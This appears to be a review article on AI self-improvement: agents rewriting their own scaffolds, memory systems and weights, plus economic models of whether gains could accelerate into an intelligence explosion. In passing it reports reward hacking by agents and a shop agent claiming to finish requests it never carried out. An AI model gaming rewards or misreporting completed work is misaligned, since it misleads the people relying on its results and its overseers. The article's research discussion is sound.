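A rewrite becomes the new starting point only if it has the highest grade so far. The hidden data affected which rewrites were accepted, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the public scores.

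The first research agent, AIDE₀, was a stripped-down version of an older one. The outer agent, AIDE-human, was a commercial product that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years. In an eight-day run, it proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for AIDE-human. Two repeat runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

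The accepted changes didn't come faster as the run went on, and the design gives little reason to expect them to. AIDE-human made all 99 proposals, editing the latest accepted rewrite each time, and the rewrites were never used to make proposals themselves. The main run was therefore self-improvement, but not recursive in the strict sense.

Picking the highest of many noisy grades also exaggerates progress. The seven gains average about 0.011, while Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. One accepted rewrite fixed a bug in a task's hidden scoring script, which had crashed on every test case whenever one failed. That repair could explain some of the rise in the grade. Four outside benchmarks played no part in choosing the rewrites, so their results are more informative. The table shows averages, with one standard error.

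| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | AIDE-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest algorithms) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

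The numbers after "AIDE" give the step at which the system accepted each version. Both evolved agents outperformed AIDE₀ on every test. AIDE₈₅ clearly beat AIDE-human on ALE-Bench, and the two were close on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The weather result is striking because the training tasks included nothing like the weather task, but it comes from one task with three attempts per agent. The evolved agents also hacked their rewards less often on a separate set of tasks.

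Much of the improvement seems to come from better use of a limited budget. AIDE₀ keeps refining its highest-scoring solution and puts the full history of its attempts into each prompt. AIDE₈₅ divides its effort among five strategies, such as making cautious changes or rewriting aggressively. Every five steps, it tries to improve the best solution so far with a different strategy. It also replaces the full history with a short summary, which makes the typical prompt about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks. If at least 15 per cent of its attempts crash, the prompt also includes up to three recurring error messages as a warning.

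These are useful improvements, but the agent also accumulated clutter. One new rule was supposed to stop it from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on finished runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent picked.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop in a separate experiment called the ignition test. They reason that gains can accelerate only if the discovered agent drives the loop better than the agent that discovered it. They used AIDE₄₇ as the outer agent in three runs and AIDE-human in three others. All six runs lasted 50 steps and started by improving AIDE₄₇'s code.

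The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with AIDE-human. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps, while AIDE-human took about 40. This could mean AIDE₄₇ needs fewer attempts, but three runs each are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say a decisive comparison would be prohibitively expensive because it would require more runs and tests of each run's final agent on the outside benchmarks.

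An agent that was clearly better at some research tasks was not measurably better at improving itself, so compounding remains unproved. However, a scaffold that a machine developed in a few days did about as well in this role as one that engineers developed over two years.

The test also didn't include runs with AIDE₀ as the outer agent. If AIDE₀ did much worse than AIDE₄₇ in that role, it would show that the rewrites had made the agent a better improver, even though it hadn't yet overtaken the human-built one. Both groups of runs finished close to the 0.778 that the main run reached. If the tasks left little room above that level, even a much better improver would have had trouble pulling ahead, which could also explain the similar final grades.

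### Why gains on a bounded score must shrink

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a simple argument for such limits. Let V₀ be an agent's starting quality, Vₜ its quality after round t, and ηₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁ the gain in that round. Suppose that no round makes the agent worse and that B is the highest quality it can reach with the kinds of edit available to it. Adding up the gains, all the intermediate values cancel:

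η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T = V_T − V₀ ≤ B − V₀.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so the total gain can't exceed a fixed limit, however long the process runs. The gain from each round must therefore shrink towards zero.

The coding agent repairs 90 of 200 bugs, or 45 per cent. If its available edits could raise that to at most 80 per cent, it can gain at most 35 percentage points. It can therefore have at most 7 rounds that gain at least five points, 35 that gain at least one point, and 350 that gain at least a tenth of a point.

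The argument doesn't show when the slowdown will come. A loop that must eventually level off can still accelerate first, and by a lot if it starts far below its ceiling. For example, an agent could make successive gains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points, which total 31 and fit within the 35 points, but the next doubling wouldn't fit.

The ceiling can also move if the agent gains new kinds of edit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that can't tell whether its repairs work because a test fails at random. The agent writes a script that runs the test in isolation, which lets it check repairs it couldn't check before. Its model hasn't changed, but it can reach better results. Suppose the coding agent could reach 60 per cent with its original tools, 70 per cent once it can run tests, and 80 per cent once it can write its own debugging tools. Its gains would shrink as it approached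 60, pick up when it began running tests, and shrink again as it approached 70.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a frozen model has a final ceiling, which would lie above all of these. If that ceiling were 85 per cent, the coding agent could gain at most 40 points in total, however it changed its scaffold. Progress towards the ceiling could still be uneven, so they want auditors to track changes to scaffolds as well as models.

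Nobody has measured such a ceiling, and an agent could get around it by calling a stronger model, as Gödel Agent did for some of its largest gains, or by having its scaffold retrain the model. Some indirect evidence suggests that the model limits what the scaffold can achieve. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a strong model that designed its own improvement process beat fixed procedures, while a medium-strength model did worse than the fixed procedures. However, the limit doesn't depend only on the model's general strength. When Srikanth and colleagues raised the budget to $20 per run, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash with the AIDE₈₅ scaffold scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench, and the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the AIDE₀ scaffold scored 1,796.

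Running more agents doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling either. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that a system that tries several agents and keeps the best answer has the same ceiling as its best agent, but reaches it sooner. A vote among the agents can beat the best one if their mistakes don't coincide too often. But when the researchers tested 30 agents built on models from one family, most failed on the same 23 of 55 tasks.

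### Do real systems level off?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked for the predicted slowdown by giving an agent up to four attempts at each of 55 software problems. They measured quality as the fraction of tests a repair passed and tracked the best result so far. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average gains in the three rounds after the first attempt were 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3 percentage points. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, they were 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 points.

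These figures fit the prediction, but they would probably look similar without a fixed ceiling. A solved problem can't improve, so it adds zero to every later average, and the remaining problems tend to be harder. The agent was also revising its repairs, not its own code, so the experiment shows gains leveling off over repeated attempts at a task but provides little evidence about repeated changes to an agent.

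Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then examined 401 sessions in which programmers at a software company worked with AI. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), commits tended to get smaller as the session went on. In a fitted model, each commit was about 77 per cent of the size of the one before. But programmers at the same company had shown the same pattern before AI tools arrived. In 9,395 sessions from 2021 and 2022, the figure was 86 per cent, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. The researchers conclude that they can't attribute the decline to a frozen model, since people also make big changes first and polish them afterwards.

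The human comparison also limits what we can infer about the long run. Each programmer's progress levelled off within a session, yet over decades programmers have built compilers, debuggers and code libraries that made later programming faster. Progress can slow within each session and still compound across sessions if the results of one become tools for the next.

### What if the score has no maximum?

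The argument depends most heavily on the assumption that quality has a maximum. The percentage of bugs repaired has one, but whether other measures do can depend on how one counts. Suppose an agent halves a program's running time in every round, from 100 seconds to 50, 25 and 12.5. The time saved in each round is 50, 25 and then 12.5 seconds, which shrinks towards zero as the argument requires. But the program becomes 2, 4 and then 8 times as fast as at the start, so its gains in speed keep growing.

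Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails for a measure without a maximum. They still expect progress to level off because an agent will overfit to a fixed set of tests, the remaining improvements become harder to find, and a score without a limit makes reward hacking more likely. These reasons are plausible but aren't part of the proof, and reward hacking would make the score misleading without limiting the agent's real ability.

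Small gains near the top of a bounded score can also matter more than they appear to. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step of a job right 99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent. A benchmark of single steps would record this improvement as a gain of less than one percentage point.

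## How do systems revise their own memory and weights?

An agent usually rewrites its scaffold as a separate job between tasks, but it can also change by keeping what it learns from each task. It can save a lesson as a note in its memory, or the system can train the lesson into the model's weights. Some systems also revise the rules for writing notes and looking them up.

One failed task shows how these levels differ. In a simulated shop from the benchmark τ²-Bench, a customer wants to return two skateboards and a smart watch, and to exchange an e-reader for a 32 GB version. After the customer confirms the details, the agent says it will take care of everything but never calls the tools for the return and the exchange, so neither happens. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that when a task required changes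 to the shop's database, the agent ended 42 per cent of its attempts without making any of them.

An agent might learn that a request isn't complete just because the customer has agreed to it. The agent could save that lesson as a note. The system could change its memory rules so that each request stays on a list until a tool confirms that it is complete. Or the model could train on the lesson until it applies it without a reminder.

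### Turning experience into notes

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory of short notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. For the shop failure, a note might have the title "Agreement is not completion" and the advice to call a tool for every request and check the result before ending the conversation.

Before each new task, the system finds the most similar earlier tasks and adds the notes from them to the agent's instructions. After the task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The system then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and saves both as new notes.

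On WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent. A rival memory that stored only successful routines reached 44.1 per cent. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5 per cent with notes from successes alone and 49.7 per cent with notes from both successes and failures. The judge that labelled attempts as successes or failures was right only 72.7 per cent of the time, but in simulations the results barely changed as its accuracy varied between 70 and 90 per cent. Perhaps a note can contain sensible advice even when the judge has mislabelled the attempt behind it.

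Notes can also get lost when a model rewrites the whole memory after each task, as some systems ask it to do. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the Darwin Gödel Machine's) describes an agent whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process), when its accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored with no notes. A shorter record isn't always worse, since AIDE₈₅ did well after replacing its full history with a summary.

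ACE avoids rewriting its whole memory by storing it as a list of separate entries. One model attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into new entries. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent, and ordinary code merges the entries and removes near-duplicates. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps by writing code, ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4 per cent with access to the correct answers during training, and to 57.2 per cent without it.

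ACE still needs a reliable signal of what worked. In AppWorld, code that fails produces an error, but a wrong label on a financial document does not. On a financial labelling test, an agent's score fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent when it updated its notes as it went without access to the correct answers.

A correct note can still do harm when a system applies it to the wrong task. For example, advice to check for a receipt is useful in a shop but pointless for answering a history question. *RIZZ* (2026) addresses this by keeping separate sets of notes for individual branches of work, families of tasks, and all tasks. A lesson needs evidence from several branches before it can apply to all tasks.

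### Redesigning the memory itself

ReasoningBank and ACE change their notes but not their methods for writing and retrieving them. People usually design these methods, and a design that suits one kind of work may not suit another. *MemEvolve* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested seven human-designed memory systems on three benchmarks of online research and found that none beat an agent without memory on all three.

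*Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) presents ALMA, a system that automates memory design. Each design is a Python program with two main functions, one that updates the memory after a task and one that retrieves from it before the next. An improver running GPT-5 picks up to five earlier designs from an archive, analyzes their code and results, and writes new ones. The rule for picking earlier designs resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

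To test a design, a fixed agent first uses it to gather experience on one set of tasks. The agent then attempts other tasks with the resulting memory frozen. ALMA produced 43 designs in 11 steps, and Xiong and colleagues chose the best for each of four text-based games. These are average success rates on held-out tasks:

| Memory | Agent using GPT-5-nano | Agent using GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.1% |
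| ReasoningBank | 7.5% | 40.1% |
| Record of the most similar past task | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| ALMA's designs | 12.3% | 53.9% |

ReasoningBank's notes, which had helped with web browsing, made little difference here. ALMA's advantage seems to come partly from specialisation. Its designs stored room layouts and object positions for household and adventure games, and general strategies for puzzles and dungeons. But in the puzzle game Baba Is AI, with GPT-5-mini, ALMA's memory scored 33.3 per cent and one human-designed memory scored 38.0.

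*MemEvolve* divides an agent's memory into four parts, which encode, store, retrieve and manage experience. In each round, an inner loop fills an empty memory while the agent works through 60 tasks, and an outer loop keeps the best design and writes three variants of it. A design evolved on an easier benchmark raised an agent's score from 69.1 to 73.3 per cent on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and by 3.5 and 5 points on two other tests. The cost of model calls hardly changed, but tasks took 32 to 48 per cent longer.

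### Recuris: changing only the memory layer

Recuris, a system by Yu and colleagues, lets an improver edit four parts of an agent's memory: its stored skills, the format it uses to track goals, its policy for fetching skills, and the checks that decide whether a goal is complete. In a shop example, a customer asks for a return and an exchange, and the goal list shows both as pending. When the agent drafts a call that would change an order, Recuris holds the call back, fetches the matching skill, and lets the agent redraft the call. A goal counts as done only when the tool's result confirms it. With this memory, the agent completed both requests.

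Between tasks, the improver reads records of failed attempts and chooses which of the four parts to repair. Its edit takes effect only if it fixes the failed task and passes a check that it hasn't harmed performance on a separate set of tasks. The model, the improver, the acceptance rule and the rest of the scaffold stay fixed, so Yu and colleagues call the recursion "bounded".

A shop memory developed with Doubao 2.0 Pro, a mid-sized model, raised that model's success rate from 58.1 to 81.4 per cent. The same memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 58.3 to 76.1 per cent and Claude Opus 5's from 72.4 to 87.9 per cent. Across all the benchmarks, Recuris improved results for 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark, but the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero for only 12 of those gains.

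Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the finished shop memory to see which ones mattered:

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither skills nor a goal list | 58.1% |
| Skills only | 60.1% |
| All the skills in every prompt, with the model deciding when to use them | 65.6% |
| Goal list only | 82.0% |
| Goal list, with skills fetched when needed | 83.6% |

The written lessons added little by themselves. Most of the gain came from keeping unfinished requests visible to the agent and checking whether it had dealt with them. For example, a list with the entry "exchange: pending" would probably have helped much more than a note that agreement isn't completion.

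The evidence that repeated rounds build on each other is weaker. Yu and colleagues ran the improvement loop three times and tested the results on 86 shop tasks held out from the improver.

| Run | Starting memory | Round 1 | Round 2 | Last version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54.1% | 63.1% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| B | 54.1% | 64.5% | 64.8% | 57.9% |
| C | 54.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 63.4% |

Run C gained less in its second round than in its first, and later lost more than it had gained in round 2. The other two runs gained little in round 2. These results give little support to the paper's conclusion, drawn from run C, that iteration compounds. When the same starting memory was tested twice, the confidence interval for the difference extended about 7 points either way, as much as run C gained in round 2. Run B declined because the agent never used the last version's memory on any of the 86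 tasks.

The acceptance rule also relied on too few tasks. It rejected 18 edits, but Yu and colleagues could not distinguish the measured effect of any of them from zero. In a further run, they recorded but did not enforce the rule's check for damage to other tasks, and the memories still gained between 14.5 and 18 points. The Statistical Gödel Machine has the same problem with small test sets.

Recuris improved results little on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that have less in common. None of the improver's edits were accepted in 13 runs. When Yu and colleagues instead let the agent try each task up to four times with the same memory, it solved 23 more of the 87 tasks. Letting the memory change between attempts added only two more.

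### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Notes have to take up space in a prompt to have any effect, whereas a lesson in the weights is available without one. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, present SEAL, a method in which a model learns to write material for its own training. They call this material a self-edit. In the main experiment, SEAL works as follows:

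1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. A program trains a copy of the model on that list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy becomes the self-edit's score.
4. After trying five self-edits for each passage, the program keeps the best one.
5. The original model trains on the best self-edits as examples of what to write, and the next round begins.

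If θ stands for the model's weights and SE for the self-edit, step 2 is

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE),

where SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example text. The copy with weights θ′ exists only to score the self-edit. Step 5 starts again from θ, so during this training the model learns to write better study material and doesn't keep what each copy learned about its passage.

A self-edit for the shop failure might include the sentences "A customer's agreement does not change an order" and "An exchange is complete only when the tool returns a receipt". Someone would also have to supply questions that test the lesson. Zweiger and colleagues used passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset that comes with questions, and they list their reliance on ready-made tests as a limitation.

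"Self-Adapting Language Models" ran two rounds of training with 50 passages each, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It then tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions, updating the model either on one passage at a time or on all 200 together.

| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
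| The passage and the model's own implications, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage barely helped the model answer questions. Training on several restatements of the facts helped more, and SEAL made the model better at writing them. In the one-passage test, its restatements beat GPT-4.1's by only about seven questions, but matching a much larger model is still a good result for a small one.

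In a second experiment, an even smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC. It could vary the examples, for instance by rotating them, and set the learning rate and number of passes through the data. SEAL raised the share of successful self-edits from 20 to 72.5 per cent. That result comes from only eight test puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. Settings that people chose solved all eight.

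### Forgetting after self-training

Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on one passage after another, keeping the changes each time. After every update, they tested it again on all the earlier passages. Accuracy on those passages gradually declined. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, happens because each update adjusts many of the weights that store older knowledge. The model didn't collapse completely, even though SEAL did nothing to prevent the losses. Zweiger and colleagues suggest lowering a self-edit's reward if it damages performance on earlier tasks.

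A shop agent that trained on today's lesson about exchanges could therefore get worse at cancelling orders, even if the training text never mentioned cancellations. Information can also be lost from memory, as ACE's 122-token example shows, but the old text still exists if the system has kept a backup, and a person can see exactly what is missing.

### Hope: learning how to learn while reading

An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed while it processes text. *Nested Learning* (2025), from Google, presents Hope, an architecture in which some weights keep changing. Hope builds on Titans, an earlier design whose memory is a small neural network that keeps learning during use.

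Such a memory learns to link a key, which works like a label, to a value, the information to recall. In a simplified version where everything is a single number, the update is

M_new = αM − η(Mk − v)k.

Here M is the memory, k the key and v the value. The memory currently returns Mk, so its error is Mk − v. The learning rate η sets how strongly the update corrects this error, and α sets how much of the old memory the update keeps. For example, if M is 2, k is 1, v is 5 and α is 1, the update changes M to 2.3 when η is 0.1 and to 3.5 when η is 0.5.

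In Hope, the parts that produce k, v, η and α are also memories, whereas a simpler design would leave them fixed after training. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the idea to image models, describes five linked memories: one for the content and one each for keys, values, the learning rate and retention. All five change as the model takes in more text. After reading the first half of a document, Hope might use an η of 0.5 for a new fact, when it would have used 0.1 earlier.

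Hope changes its own learning rule by changing the quantities in the equation, while the equation itself stays as its designers wrote it. It has no step that proposes a new rule, tests it and rejects it if it does worse. Changing the rule without such a check can make learning unstable, so *VisionHOPE* had to control the size of the updates in image models.

Hope's self-modifying part has a complex learning rule but can't store much information, so its output goes to a second, larger memory with a simpler rule. Its blocks update at different frequencies, so some follow the current text closely while others keep information for longer.

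### What each kind of change costs, and how to undo it

| What changes | Cost | How long it lasts | How to undo it | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | A few model calls, plus the cost of reading the notes in later prompts | Until a person or program deletes them | Delete the note | The note |
| Memory rules | Many test runs for each design | Until the next redesign | Restore the old code, then deal with notes made under the new rules | The code |
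| Weights, in SEAL | 30–45 seconds to test one self-edit, and about 6 hours per round on two high-end chips | As long as the model stays in use, though later training can erode it | Restore a saved copy and lose any later learning | The training text, but not what the model learned from it |
| Weights, in Hope | A small calculation as the model reads | Longer in the blocks that update rarely | Restore an earlier saved state | Only numbers |

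Long notes cost less to use than their length suggests. When Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with GPT-5.1, the provider could reuse its earlier processing for 91.8 per cent of the input, which cut input costs by 82.6 per cent. Because the notes are separate from the model's weights, people can also remove a customer's private details or an outdated rule without retraining the model.

A readable memory can still be hard to understand. Over eight accepted edits, Recuris added 51 skills, revised two and deleted none, and its memory came to include 17 pairs of near-duplicates. When Yu and colleagues removed skills from one version, including the largest skill, performance hardly changed. Someone could read and understand every skill in that memory without knowing which ones mattered or noticing any decline in safe behaviour as the memory grew.

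### Which of these systems are recursive?

ReasoningBank and ACE improve themselves without strict recursion, because their procedures for making notes never change. ALMA and MemEvolve do change how the agent makes notes, so it can get better at learning from later tasks, but the outer process that designs these changes stays fixed.

Recuris also has a fixed improver. Yu and colleagues call the system recursive because each accepted edit changes how the agent behaves, which changes the evidence used for the next edit. In Dong and colleagues' notation, the experience ξₖ changes while the improvement process Φ stays the same. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the improver on different software, the final score moved by only 1.5 points, well within the noise, so the improver may not have been what limited progress.

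Hope comes closer to meeting Dong and colleagues' definition, since what it learns changes how it learns next. To meet the full definition, it would also have to learn better than a copy whose key, value, learning-rate and retention memories had stopped changing.

SEAL has the strongest claim of the seven. Training changes the same weights that generate the self-edits, so the improver itself changes. The rise from 39.7 to 47.0 per cent is also close to the comparison that Dong and colleagues ask for, because it compares the model's self-edits before and after training. But people wrote the training procedure and supplied the tests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) also points out that SEAL's self-edits can specify only training data and settings, although in principle a self-edit could be any program. SEAL's gains shrank quickly, with most coming in the first two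 rounds.

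## How fast could the gains come?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues dispute that certainty in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Even if every machine designs a better one, each design may take longer than the last, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. An explosion happens only if the machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

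### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency (A). If a new method lets a laboratory train an equally capable model with half the computing power, A doubles. Two feedback loops affect how quickly A grows. In the self-feedback loop, existing methods make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the capability loop, greater efficiency produces more capable models, which help find further improvements.

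The strength of each link is an elasticity, and the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If Ȧ is the rate at which efficiency improves, C is the models' capability, and ε(Y, X) is the elasticity of Y with respect to X, then efficiency keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is Ȧ divided by A. If A rises by one per cent and improvements also arrive one per cent faster, the growth rate stays the same. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the self-feedback term alone is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research effort.

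As an invented example, suppose the self-feedback term is 0.5 and a one per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by half a per cent. If one per cent more capability makes improvements arrive 0.8 per cent faster, the total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and growth slows. If it makes them arrive 1.2 per cent faster, the total is 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, and growth accelerates. If the total is E, each tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 10^(E − 1). The table assumes that efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year and that the elasticities stay constant.

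| | Total of 0.9 | Total of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after a tenfold gain | 79% | 126% |
| Growth rate after a thousandfold gain | 50% | 200% |
| Time for the first tenfold gain | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| Time for the second | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Time for the third | 4.1 years | 1.3 years |

These two cases would be hard to tell apart during the first two years. Even when growth fizzles, efficiency rises a thousandfold in ten years, compared with five years in the accelerating case. After ten years, the equation for the accelerating case goes to infinity, which is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion. No real process can do that, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point. The researchers expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts".

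### An estimate for current AI

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product has to exceed 1.

The first factor is how much algorithmic progress comes from a given growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate for this factor is 1.

The second is how much research effort rises with the models' capability. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they work out how large it would have to be.

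The third factor is how much capability rises with efficiency, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 for this factor.

The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

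Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

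The result is sensitive to the first factor. Their paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of the threefold one lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and effort may well be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

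The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so a point gained today may be worth more than the average. They call the calculation very rough, and it is best read as evidence that the answer could be above or below the threshold.

### Fast progress without self-amplification

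Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by treating improvements rather like infections. His reproduction number determines whether a small gain in research ability leads to a larger or smaller gain in the next development cycle:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, integration and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains amplify when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

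If a is 0.3, σ is 0.2 and only half of the potential benefit reaches the next model, R is 0.75. If the company gets better at checking and using what its AI produces, so that 80 per cent of the benefit survives, R rises to 1.2. In this invented case, the company crosses the threshold without a smarter model, and possibly with people still reviewing every result. The losses in what Lambert calls "lossy self-improvement" would keep χ low.

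More researchers or more chips would speed up progress, but in Burtsev's simplest model they don't change R, because easy ideas run out correspondingly faster. A laboratory can therefore advance very quickly with R below 1, while one whose R has just passed 1 may seem to be making ordinary progress. This means you can't tell from a steep benchmark curve alone whether R is above 1.

The time between generations sets a further limit. An improvement can't help with research until it is part of a working successor, so a small extra gain can grow by a factor of at most R per cycle, however fast the research goes. If R is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. With three-month cycles, it could grow about fivefold. Scaffolds can be revised faster than models. AIDE² tried 99 rewrites in eight days, whereas a new frontier model can take months to develop.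 But the gains from rewriting scaffolds probably level off if the model's weights stay fixed.

Amplification can also end, because σ rises as the remaining ideas become harder to find, and R eventually falls below 1 unless a new architecture opens up new opportunities. Amplification can also occur across an industry when no single company can sustain it. For example, a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories might lead to a further gain of 0.6 at the same laboratory and 0.5 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory could sustain amplification alone, but each gain of 1 leads to further gains of 1.1 in total.

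### Experiments and computing power

The most disputed bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the laboratory has the same number of chips to test them, many will have to wait.

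How much this slows progress depends on whether research labour can substitute for computing power. For example, better researchers might need fewer experiments because they choose them more carefully. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI companies, and got conflicting answers. Their basic model suggests that labour and computing power are substitutes, in which case abundant AI labour could make up for scarce chips. Their second model accounts for experiments on frontier AI systems needing more computing power as those systems grow. It suggests that labour and computing power are complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back however much labour was available.

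Cunningham and colleagues consider these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that past returns to software research are high enough for fully automated research to accelerate itself rapidly without additional chips. They expect compute-intensive experiments and long training runs to slow this process but probably not prevent it. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same number of chips can run more experiments.

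However, some algorithms may help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They describe an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is training computing power. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until T also increases. They also suggest a less restrictive explanation, that researchers found methods suited to large models because companies kept building larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that work at a fixed scale.

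### Data and human judgement

Data may be another limit. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering the text used for pretraining probably gives a one-time gain, but AI systems could help create the exercises used in later training. Other researchers think most algorithmic progress has made better use of existing data, in which case data would be less of a constraint.

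Some parts of research also benefit less from AI than others, and these can come to use most of the total resources. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages, each using 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that stage cuts the total from 100 to 55, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5. No improvement in that stage can make training twice as efficient, because the other stage still uses 50 units.

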